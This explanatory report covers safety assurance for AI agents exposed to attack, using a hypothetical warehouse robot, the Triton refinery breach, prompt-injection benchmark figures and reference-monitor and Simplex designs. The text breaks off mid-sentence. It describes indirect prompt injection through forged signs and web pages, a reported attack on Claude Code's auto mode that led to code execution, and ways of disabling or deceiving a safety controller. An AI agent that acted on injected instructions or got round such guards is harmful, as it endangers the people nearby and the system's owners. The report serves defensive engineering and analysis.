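# Safety assurance for AI agents when a security breach can defeat a safety function

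## Safety functions, security breaches and AI agents

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in the setting where people use it. Much of this work concerns safety functions, such as a refinery's emergency shutdown or a vehicle's automatic brake. Each one brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazard. For most of the discipline's history, engineers have asked how often such a function fails by chance or through human error. Once computers were connected, they also had to ask whether someone could make it fail on purpose. AI agents make that question harder to ignore because they act on text from many sources.

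A hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods along aisles where people also work. An AI agent reads customer orders, signs on the walls and messages from staff, and chooses the robot's routes. The agent is built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. A separate braking controller reads a laser scanner and stops the wheels when anything comes within a set distance. The controller does not process language or plan routes, and the agent does not operate the brake.

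### Accidents and attacks

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, in this case a moving robot with a person in its path. A safe state is a condition in which the system poses no unacceptable risk. For this robot, that usually means standing still, though not in front of a fire exit. The safety function is braking near obstacles. Engineers may add others, such as a filter that rejects dangerous routes or a check on which actions the agent has permission to take. The components that carry out these functions form the robot's safety layer.

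A breach is an event in which an attacker gains influence they should not have over data, software, settings or equipment. A threat is a possible cause of a breach, such as a thief who wants to get stock out of the building. The attack surface is every point at which an attacker can influence the system. For the robot, it includes the wall signs, staff messages, the scanner, the controller's settings and every software update.

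*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, and security concerns deliberate attack. The paper illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch corruption, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. With a 32-bit checksum, random corruption leaves the message and checksum matching, and so goes undetected, in about one in four billion cases. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a matching checksum and go undetected every time. To detect an attacker's changes, the sender needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

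The one-in-four-billion figure is correct, but it doesn't apply to the attacker. The figures engineers use for safety functions have the same limitation.

### How engineers grade a safety function

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety functions. For functions that act rarely, its main measure is the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when the hazard is present. The standard divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table combines the ranges in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) with the hourly ranges in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

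| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand measure suits an emergency shutdown that a plant needs once in several years. A robot's brake may act many times an hour, so the hourly measure suits it better.

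For hardware, engineers calculate the probability from component failure rates and the interval between tests. Suppose that dangerous faults arise at a rate λ and go unnoticed until a full test, run every T hours, finds and clears them. A fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests, so the function is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. With two such faults per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the probability is 0.0088, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing the same hardware monthly lowers it to 0.0007, which is in the SIL 3 range.

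The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes the standard, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures caused by, for example, a wrong specification, a software error or a mistake in maintenance. It says the idea of the safety integrity level (SIL) arose because systematic failures became more important as systems grew more complex. A failure rate describes design errors poorly, so a higher SIL also sets stricter requirements for how engineers specify, build and check the function.

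The expected accident rate is the rate at which dangerous conditions arise multiplied by the probability that the safety function fails. If the pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous level once in ten years, and the shutdown function fails on one demand in 1,000, an accident happens on average once in 10,000 years. An attacker can change both numbers. If the attacker disables the shutdown function, it fails on every demand, and the expected interval between accidents falls from 10,000 years to ten. If the attacker can also raise the pressure, they can choose when the accident happens. Regular tests help only if the altered function fails them. Security standards therefore grade protection against attack separately, using security levels that refer to the attacker's means and skill.

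### AI agents and prompt injection

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as hybrid software systems that combine traditional components with AI models. The language model analyses the user's task, makes a plan and chooses actions. A memory holds knowledge and a record of earlier actions. The agent interacts with its environment through functions called tools. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching or reading a file, and execution tools change something, such as by sending an email or running a command.

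To use a tool, the model writes a request. Ordinary software around the model recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model continues from this text with either another request or a final answer. In the warehouse, for example, the agent might receive an order for twelve boxes, look up the shelf, plan a route through aisle 4, read an "aisle closed" sign on the way and ask the navigation software for a detour.

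The same loop allows prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent reads so that it acts on them as if its user had given them. In older software, programmers can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a well-written database application passes a customer's name through a channel reserved for data, so the database does not run the name as a command, whatever the customer types. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the words on the sign and the results of tools as one stream of text, and any part of that stream can affect what it writes next. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give the user's request more weight than a stranger's web page, but the models learn only a tendency, which can fail on text unlike their training data.

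The agent also cannot ignore everything it reads while it works. The robot should follow a genuine sign saying that an aisle is closed, but a forged sign reaches it through the same camera and may look identical.

Kim and colleagues sort these attacks by the attacker's position. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no contact with the agent but plants instructions where it will find them, such as in a web page or document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the user's input. The description of a third-party tool can also contain an attacker's instructions. The survey treats false data separately, since a wrong value can do damage without containing any instruction. For the robot, a wrong shelf location in the stock database would be false data, and a planted sign with a new destination would be indirect prompt injection.

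The survey also describes a trade-off between flexibility and security. A simple chatbot that reads only what its user types, and can only write text back, offers an attacker few ways in. Each added text source, tool or memory store enlarges the attack surface. The warehouse robot is near the flexible end because it reads whatever text is on the walls, its agent plans each route afresh, and its actions are physical. Its designers can limit the agent from outside the model. The strictest form of such a limit is a reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof check on every protected action. The braking controller also limits the robot, but it only guards against collisions.

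### The Triton attack

The best-known breach of an industrial safety system happened in 2017 and involved no AI. Intruders used malware, which investigators named Triton, Trisis or HatMan, to take control of safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) sets out the sequence of events from public accounts.

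The controllers were Triconex units, made by Schneider Electric and used to shut the plant down in an emergency. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early technical analysis by an industrial security firm, explains how such equipment works. Safety controllers operate independently of the ordinary control system. When they detect a dangerous temperature or pressure, they stop rotating machinery or cut off the inflow or heating of gases. Each Triconex controller has three processor modules that run the same logic and vote on the output. If one module disagrees with the other two, the controller removes it from service, so a single corrupted bit cannot lead to a wrong decision. The output cards of safety controllers can usually fall back to a safe setting if the main processors fail entirely.

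The intruders entered through the company's office network, crossed into the plant network and reached the workstation from which engineers program the safety controllers. By then they had been in the company's networks for almost a year, according to *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* by Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), whose firm responded to the incident. A physical key on the controllers was in the position that permits reprogramming, and Dragos pointed out that this made tampering much more likely to succeed. The malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

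The intrusion then caused two shutdowns. On 2 June 2017 the malware accidentally tripped one controller, and the refinery stopped. Engineers attributed the trip to a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reported that the June inquiry included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no security analysis. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the later shutdown, considered this a missed opportunity. The intruders kept their access for another two months. On the evening of 4 August six controllers started a safety shutdown, while engineers in the control room, according to E&E News, saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

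This time investigators searched more widely and found the malware. Idaho National Laboratory says the immediate cause of the shutdown was a failed validation check on the application code of the redundant processors, and the FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The refinery was shut down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but there was no physical damage.

Dragos cautioned in 2017 that a security breach of a safety system does not necessarily compromise safety, as long as the system still fails safe. The system did fail safe in the August shutdown. However, comparing redundant processors is a good defence against random faults, and it caught this attack because the attackers' software was faulty. Malware without those bugs might have stayed in the controllers until the refinery needed the controllers to work.

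The attackers' intent is less clear than what they reached. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, US prosecutors allege that the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working while the equipment appeared to run normally. The allegation comes from an indictment and has not been proved in court. The security firm FireEye, in an assessment quoted by Security Affairs, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a capability to cause physical damage and shut the plant down inadvertently.

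There is little direct evidence that the intruders planned an accident. Dragos never received the modules containing the replacement safety logic, so it could not determine what they would have done. Dark Reading (2018) reported that investigators had found no code for causing physical damage. Disabling a safety controller also does not cause an accident unless the process itself goes wrong. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government malware report, explains that safety systems do not directly control the process, and that a plant that is running correctly will keep running without them. Miller and colleagues found that the intruders made no attempt to manipulate the refinery's processes, although they also had a foothold in the system that ran them. An analyst writing for the training organisation SANS suspected that Triton had a companion tool for manipulating the processes, and thought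 the refinery might have been only a test site.

Together, the reports are strong evidence that the attackers were preparing to alter safety functions. They do not show whether the attackers planned to cause an accident at this refinery or were practising for another target.

### Four ways to defeat a safety function

Triton was an attempt at *disabling*, a breach that stops or alters the safety function itself. In the warehouse, an attacker might set the braking controller's stopping distance to zero. Dragos judged that causing physical destruction through a plant's safety system is difficult, because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the process and any other safeguards around it. Attacking a warehouse robot takes much less knowledge, because anyone can predict what happens when a heavy vehicle does not brake for a person. An attacker who has disabled the brake may need only a forged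 message to the agent to send the robot down a crowded aisle.

*Deceiving* leaves the safety function intact but feeds it false information. The braking controller receives a scanner reading that shows a clear aisle, and the robot drives on towards the person standing there. An engineer who inspects the controller afterwards finds the correct software and settings, and the controller passes its routine test.

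Many safety functions stop the system when conditions are uncertain, and attackers can exploit that too. *False activation* is a breach that makes the safety function act when there is no hazard. For example, a false reading shows an obstacle, and the robot halts across the busiest aisle. This happened twice at Petro Rabigh, apparently without the attackers intending it. Dragos considered a forced shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a safety system and the easiest to achieve. The security consultant Ralph Langner told Dark Reading that an attacker who wants a shutdown may not even need to breach the safety system, because triggering the condition it responds to is enough. These stops interrupt production, and after several unexplained ones, operators begin to doubt the equipment. In a warehouse, they may be tempted to switch it off.

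The remaining possibility is *harm within limits*, in which a breach makes the agent do damage that the safety function was not designed to prevent. For example, an attacker could send the agent a forged message that a drum of solvent belongs beside the battery chargers. The robot would take it there at normal speed, keeping its distance from everyone on the way. Prompt injection can be enough to cause this, without access to the controller or the scanner. A braking controller certified to SIL 4 would not prevent it, because the robot never comes near an obstacle.

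## Why independent safeguards fail together under attack

Suppose the warehouse robot's designers add a filter that rejects dangerous routes. Some dangers now have two safeguards. If the agent plans to drive at speed down an aisle full of staff, the filter should reject the route, and if it doesn't, the brake should still stop the robot. Someone gets hurt only if both fail. For accidental faults, multiplying the two failure rates sometimes gives nearly the right probability of that happening.

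### Multiplying failure rates

Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. For any two safeguards A and B, independent or not,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given that A fails).

Independence is the extra assumption that lets engineers replace the last term with B's ordinary failure rate.

Suppose the filter lets through 1 dangerous route in 100, and the controller fails to brake 1 time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together 1 time in 100,000. But if both safeguards take their settings from the same maintenance server, an attacker who breaches the filter might also be able to make the controller fail, say 1 time in 10. Both would then fail 1 time in 1,000 (1/100 × 1/10), which is 100 times as often. The controller's overall failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so testing each safeguard separately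 would not reveal the problem.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a power cut, overheating or a technician's repeated mistake, makes several components fail. Engineers estimate the share of faults that have a common cause and call it β. Suppose a plant has two identical shutdown channels, either of which can stop it. With yearly tests, as in the earlier example, each channel is out of action 0.88% of the time. If faults arise separately, both are out about 0.01% of the time. If β is 5%, shared faults add another 0.044%, over four times as much as the separate ones. Beyond a certain point, a third or fourth identical channel hardly helps, because the shared causes remain.

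Engineers can estimate β from experience with equipment because power cuts and technicians' mistakes recur at fairly steady rates. An attacker who learns about a shared maintenance server will target it deliberately, so a β estimated from accidents doesn't apply to attacks.

### Searching and retrying

The filter's failure rate of 1 in 100 is also an average over the routes its engineers tried. Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker can search for routes that the filter gets wrong. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 attempts would give 95%. The attacker can then reuse whichever route worked, and the filter fails almost every time. If 1 breach in 10 still opens the controller, the chance that both fail is now close to 1 in 10.

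Attacks on language models succeed more often when attackers can retry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reported a test of the model's successor, Opus 4.6, in which it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

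Newer models resist attacks much better, but retrying still helps the attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen.

These attempts are not independent. If they were, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would have become 99% after 100 attempts, well above the 63% that Gray Swan measured. Attacks succeed quickly in some situations and never in others. In the system card's computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The 0.54% average therefore doesn't match the rate in any single scenario, and an attacker who finds the weak one can concentrate on it.

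Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker. Outside a test, attackers usually can't practise on the deployment they want to breach, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. This is a fair point about the warehouse if staff review the messages the filter rejects, but it is weaker if the robot is a commercial model, because an attacker could buy one and practise at home.

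### Safeguards at different points

One common way to seek independence is to place safeguards at different points. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the automatic mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, does this. Probes scan tool results for hidden instructions, and a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each action before it runs. According to the system card, the two layers "fail independently" because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions.

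An attack must get past both layers, but their positions don't show how often an attack that defeats the probes also defeats the classifier. A request may pass both because it looks like ordinary work.

Even without an attacker, very different safeguards, such as a human reviewer and a classifier, tend to miss the same things. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests they had to approve or reject. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and a classifier stopped 937. If human and classifier failures were independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped only six.

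The system card's figures also give a rough estimate of how often attacks that defeat the model defeat the probes as well. In coding tests against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without probes and 0.18% with them, so about a third of the successful attacks got past the probes too. For Claude Mythos 5, the figures were 0.45% and 0.41%, or about nine in ten. The estimates come from separate runs with few successes, but they suggest that engineers can't assume a safeguard will fail at the same rate on different systems.

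### What a test with no successful attacks proves

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test the automatic mode in July 2026. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. All 720 attempts against Claude Opus 5 reportedly failed, and two other Claude models had the same result.

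The true success rate may be above zero even when no attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, which is about 0.4% for 720 attempts with no successes.

That bound assumes 720 independent trials, but ten runs of one scenario are not independent, as the single weak scenario in the computer-use test showed. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound is about 4%. Both bounds cover only attacks like the ones tested. Those attacks can work, since 5.83% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in a comparable mode of OpenAI's own programming agent. But Trajectory Labs had tuned them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against the models under test.

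The result is also weak evidence of how well the probes and the classifier work, because the models left them almost no successful attacks to stop. With those safeguards off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one in 720.

Two other tests are more informative about the safeguards. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% in a test that included attacks Anthropic never saw. In the system card's browser tests, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the automatic mode on. If the 71 scenarios are treated as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on how often the safeguards fail when the model has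 already failed. That is good evidence that the layers help against attacks of this kind.

Testing alone cannot establish the 1 in 100,000 chance of joint failure in the warehouse example. By the rule of three, engineers would need 300,000 independent attempts without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give a more pessimistic rule in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If nothing else is known about a system, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. They add that any such forecast assumes the future will be like the past, and that engineers therefore have to check for changes in the system's exposure to attack.

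For Claude Code, the assumption failed within weeks. In late August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported a targeted attack on the same model in the same mode. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, the attacker's code ended up running on the user's computer. The reported success rates were 60% to 80%. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three of five runs for the main version, and three of five and four of five for two configurations of a second version.

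The attack succeeded in ten of fifteen runs. If the runs are treated as independent, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 38% to 88%. The sample is small, but it is large enough to rule out a 4% success rate for this attack. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger considers the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

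The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured an average over a fixed set of attacks prepared on another model, while Rehberger measured one attack that he had built for this target. He expected the model to be cautious and designed the attack so that a sensible refusal led it towards the next step. Each step looked harmless by itself. Anthropic told him that the mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, was "not a security guarantee". Anthropic similarly warns in its system card that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

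### Whether an attack has a probability

If a success rate can go from zero to 60% or more when a different person attacks, it may be a mistake to use probabilities for attacks at all. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin makes this argument. Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, starts from the usual definition of risk in safety engineering, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The argument can be set out in five premises:

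1. When a system enters a dangerous state by accident, it does so with some frequency, and engineers can use that frequency as a probability.
2. A deliberate attack has to pass through several stages. A vulnerability exists, someone learns of it, they work out which state is dangerous, someone develops a way to cause that state, and someone puts it in place.
3. Until a working method exists, the chance of harm is the same as the accidental frequency.
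4. Once a method exists, the chance of harm depends on whether someone has the motive, skill and access to use it.
5. These are social facts, which can change greatly while the equipment stays the same, and engineers have no means of estimating them.

Ladkin concludes that "probability" is the wrong concept for security risk. In one of his examples, an electrical protection device malfunctions about once a year, and the safety analysis allows for that. An intruder then reprograms the device to malfunction, a technician replaces it, and the intruder reprograms the replacement the next day, so malfunctions now happen daily.

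Ladkin proposes recording how few barriers remain between an attacker and the hazard, along with the severity of the harm, instead of a probability. A forged sign in the warehouse would rate badly because it uses the robot's ordinary input and changes nothing inside the robot, so no barrier remains once someone has found a forgery that works. The rating does not depend on how often people will try it.

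The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. Engineers already assign probabilities to human behaviour, such as an operator missing an alarm, so the better reason for treating attackers differently is that they respond to the defence. An attacker may choose a target because its owners have stopped watching it, whereas an engineer's estimate that operators rarely miss alarms does not make them miss more.

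Another line of research accepts that time is the wrong measure and uses attacker effort instead. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) compared a security breach to a system failure and proposed measuring the effort an attacker spends before a breach, much as reliability engineers measure hours of operation before a failure. Effort includes skill, money and equipment as well as time. They described the work as tentative and listed open questions, including how to measure effort.

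In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) analyzed experiments in which people tried to break into a computer system. They suggested that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which reliability engineers also use for random hardware faults. The usual reliability mathematics therefore worked for known methods used by a known group of attackers. There were too few breaches in the inventive phase to support the same claim about new methods.

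The success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts belong to the same tradition, with the attempt as the unit of effort. This unit is crude because counting Rehberger's fifteen runs, for example, leaves out the work of designing the attack, which probably took most of the effort. Ladkin also points out that any measure of effort is a problem when a working method can be sold or given away. The first attacker may need months to develop a method that the next can use in an afternoon, so a measurement goes out of date the day someone publishes the method.

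Ladkin argues convincingly against any claim that a product has a fixed yearly probability of a successful attack. The argument does not rule out measuring how often particular attackers succeeded, if the result is reported along with who they were, what they knew and how long they tried. The warehouse operator can use a report that a skilled team failed to get past the filter in two weeks, but nobody can derive from it the 1 in 100 figure required for the multiplication.

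### Diverse safeguards and simple guards

Engineers have long tried to reduce common-cause failures through diversity, building safeguards on different principles, by different teams or with different components. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but it is hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby say that there is no feasible way to validate that independence and no strong reason to believe in it. Some situations are hard to interpret, and every component may get them wrong.

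In the warehouse example, engineers would need to see the brake work in about 3,000 filter failures to confirm by testing that the controller fails no more than 1 time in 1,000 when the filter has already failed. At one filter failure per 100 dangerous routes, that would take 300,000 trials, the same number as before.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely more on guards, components that check a system's behaviour while it runs and step in when it breaks a safety rule. They distinguish guards that use machine learning from those that don't. A self-driving car's guard may need a learned model to recognise pedestrians, and nobody yet knows how to give strong assurance for such a model. A drone flown by AI can have a guard made of conventional navigation and guidance equipment, which takes over if the drone leaves its permitted airspace. Engineers can examine the whole design of a guard like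 this. The same is true of the robot's braking controller, but not of a route filter built on a language model, even if the filter comes from a different company than the agent.

For a simple enough guard, engineers can argue that it contains no relevant faults at all, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "possibly perfect". This changes the calculation. A faultless guard never fails, so both safeguards can fail only if the guard has a fault:

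P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(the guard has a fault).

The last term is the probability engineers assign to the braking controller having a fault. If they are 95% confident that it has none, the term is 5%. With the filter's failure rate of 1 in 100, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 2,000. This bound is higher than 1 in 100,000, but it holds up better under attack. If an attacker can get past the filter every time, the bound rises to 5%. It goes no higher however many people attack or how hard they try, because retrying does not create faults in a design that has none.

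This argument is more useful against attackers than any that multiplies measured failure rates, but few AI developers had adopted it when Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reviewed their safety plans in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They found that the corporate and national frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence, such as having people try to break the model, and on adjusting the model itself. They recommend that where developers can give only weak assurance for one component, another should compensate.

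A faultless guard is one that meets the requirements its designers set, and those requirements can be inadequate. According to the same paper, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a faultless braking controller would still let the robot deliver solvent to the battery chargers. The 5% also applies only to the controller that the engineers examined, not to one whose stopping distance an attacker has since set to zero.

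## Keeping the safety layer out of the attacker's reach

A proof that the braking controller has no faults no longer applies once an attacker has altered the controller. Designers therefore have to separate the safety layer from everything an attacker might take over, starting with the agent.

### What separation means

A safety layer is separate from an agent when the agent, if compromised, cannot change the layer's code, settings, updates, power, credentials or output. An agent is compromised when an attacker controls what it does, either through prompt injection or by taking over the computer it runs on. Designers should assume that the attacker controls the whole computer, because such an attacker can send messages that the language model would never write.

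| Path | What the attacker could do | How designers can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Replace the braking program | Store the program in memory that the agent's computer cannot write to |
| Settings | Raise the braking strength that the controller assumes | Allow changes only at the robot, with a physical key |
| Updates | Send an altered version through the update service | Accept only versions with a digital signature that the agent's computer cannot produce |
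| Power | Cut the controller's supply | Fit a brake that springs shut when the power fails |
| Credentials | Log in to the controller as a technician | Keep maintenance passwords off the agent's computer |
| Output | Send drive commands straight to the motors | Wire the motors so that every command goes through the controller |

False scanner readings are not in the table because they leave the safety layer unchanged. A perfectly separated controller can still be deceived.

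Some paths to the safety layer are indirect, such as the shared maintenance server described earlier or the engineer's workstation at Petro Rabigh. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, divides a robot into four layers, with the power supply in the lowest and remote updates in the highest, and traces how an attack on one layer spreads to the others. An inspector who checks only the wiring around the controller would miss a route through the update service.

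An attacker can also reach the safety layer through people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, includes human error among the problems a secure design must allow for, such as an administrator making a policy too permissive. A compromised agent could tell a technician that the brake is too sensitive and ask for a different setting. If the technician agrees, the attacker has changed the controller without breaking into it. Whoever approves such changes needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

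The agent has to be able to ask the robot to move, so the designers can't disconnect it completely. If every drive command goes through the controller, the agent can send input to the safety layer, and a flaw in how the controller handles that input could let an attacker in. The position paper compares the controller to an operating system, which has to handle any request from a hostile program safely. The designers can make this easier by limiting what the controller accepts. The agent's computer sends two numbers, a speed and a steering angle, and the controller discards everything else. A filter that has to read the agent's plans in ordinary language can't limit its input this tightly.

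### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. They are called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy. If the guarantee is that the robot stops before it hits an obstacle, the base includes the scanner, the brake, the controller (its processor, program and settings), the wiring between them, and the key that signs updates. If the agent is kept separate from these components, it isn't part of the base.

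If the designers save money by running the braking program on the agent's computer, the base also includes that computer's operating system. Linux, for example, has tens of millions of lines of code. A flaw in any part of the operating system that the agent can reach might give an attacker control of the brake.

The reference monitor comes from a similar problem with shared computers. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine, and any of them might write a program to take it over. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

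- **It must be tamper-proof.** If the agent can rewrite the check, the check is worthless.
- **It must always be invoked.** Security engineers call this complete mediation. On the robot, no drive command may reach the motors by another route, including commands from a diagnostic tool or a remote control.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** Engineers have to be able to analyse and test it completely, or they can't know that it meets the other requirements.

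Anderson used these requirements to explain why GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, could not be made secure. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But for tasks such as reading or writing files, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

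A route filter built on a language model has the same problem with size. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that nobody can prove such a model will always enforce its policy. The filter may still be worth having because it can reject dangerous plans that a braking controller doesn't detect. But a guarantee that depends on the filter is only as good as its measured performance, and performance under attack is hard to measure.

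*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five boundaries where an agent system can lose isolation. One lies between an agent's decisions and its actions, where the paper calls for enough separation for a check to delay or block an unsafe decision before it has any effect. The braking controller belongs at this boundary. It can't stop a forged sign from influencing the agent's plan, but it can check the resulting movement.

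### The Simplex design

Refusing a command is not enough to make a moving robot safe. If the controller ignores an order to speed up, the robot keeps rolling at its current speed, so something has to take over and bring it to a safe state.

The Simplex architecture has three components. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions and may be too complicated to verify. A simple safety controller can keep the system safe but does little else. A decision module switches between the two controllers. Engineers also call designs like this run-time assurance, because the assurance comes from checks during operation rather than from proof that the complex controller is correct.

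In the warehouse robot, the agent and its navigation software are the complex controller. The braking controller contains both the decision module and the safety controller, whose only action is to brake. Many times a second, they go through these steps:

1. The navigation software proposes a speed and steering angle.
2. The decision module reads the robot's actual speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
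3. It calculates how close the robot could get before the next check if it followed the command, and whether the brake could still stop it in time from there.
4. If the brake could, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the safety controller brakes.
5. The navigation software gets control back only once there is a clear margin, so that the robot doesn't switch rapidly back and forth.

The safety argument works like a proof by induction. A state is recoverable if the brake can still stop the robot before the obstacle. The robot starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the decision module either lets through a command that leads to another recoverable state or applies the brake while it can still work. The robot therefore never reaches a state where a collision is unavoidable. The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its commands, so it holds whether the agent is good,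 confused or under an attacker's control.

The design does depend on its designers knowing which states are recoverable. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built it for two machines controlled by neural networks. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must balance upright. The safety controller can catch the rod only within a certain range of positions and speeds, and the researchers calculated a region inside that range. The region may exclude some recoverable states, but this only makes the system switch to the safety controller earlier than necessary. For the other machine, a small rover with a camera and laser scanner, they used a safety envelope, which is a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. The warehouse robot needs a similar envelope.

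Simplex can prevent only the dangers its designers have described to the decision module. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, give the example of Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers. It drove motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz up to 1,410 hertz and then down to 2 hertz, which could damage them. A decision module that didn't monitor this frequency would have passed every command.

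### How one wrong setting defeats the brake

The robot's envelope depends on a short calculation. Suppose it travels at v = 2 m/s, takes t = 0.2 s to react and then slows at a = 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m.

The controller must therefore start to react when an obstacle is 1.4 m away. This assumes the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would cover another 1.9 m in the 1.2 s the robot takes to stop, so a real design would need a larger margin.

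Now suppose a breach changes the braking setting from 2 to 4 m/s². The brake itself is no stronger, but the controller calculates a stopping distance of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 m and waits until the obstacle is that close. The robot uses up 0.4 m while it reacts and has 0.5 m left in which to brake. Its speed on impact is

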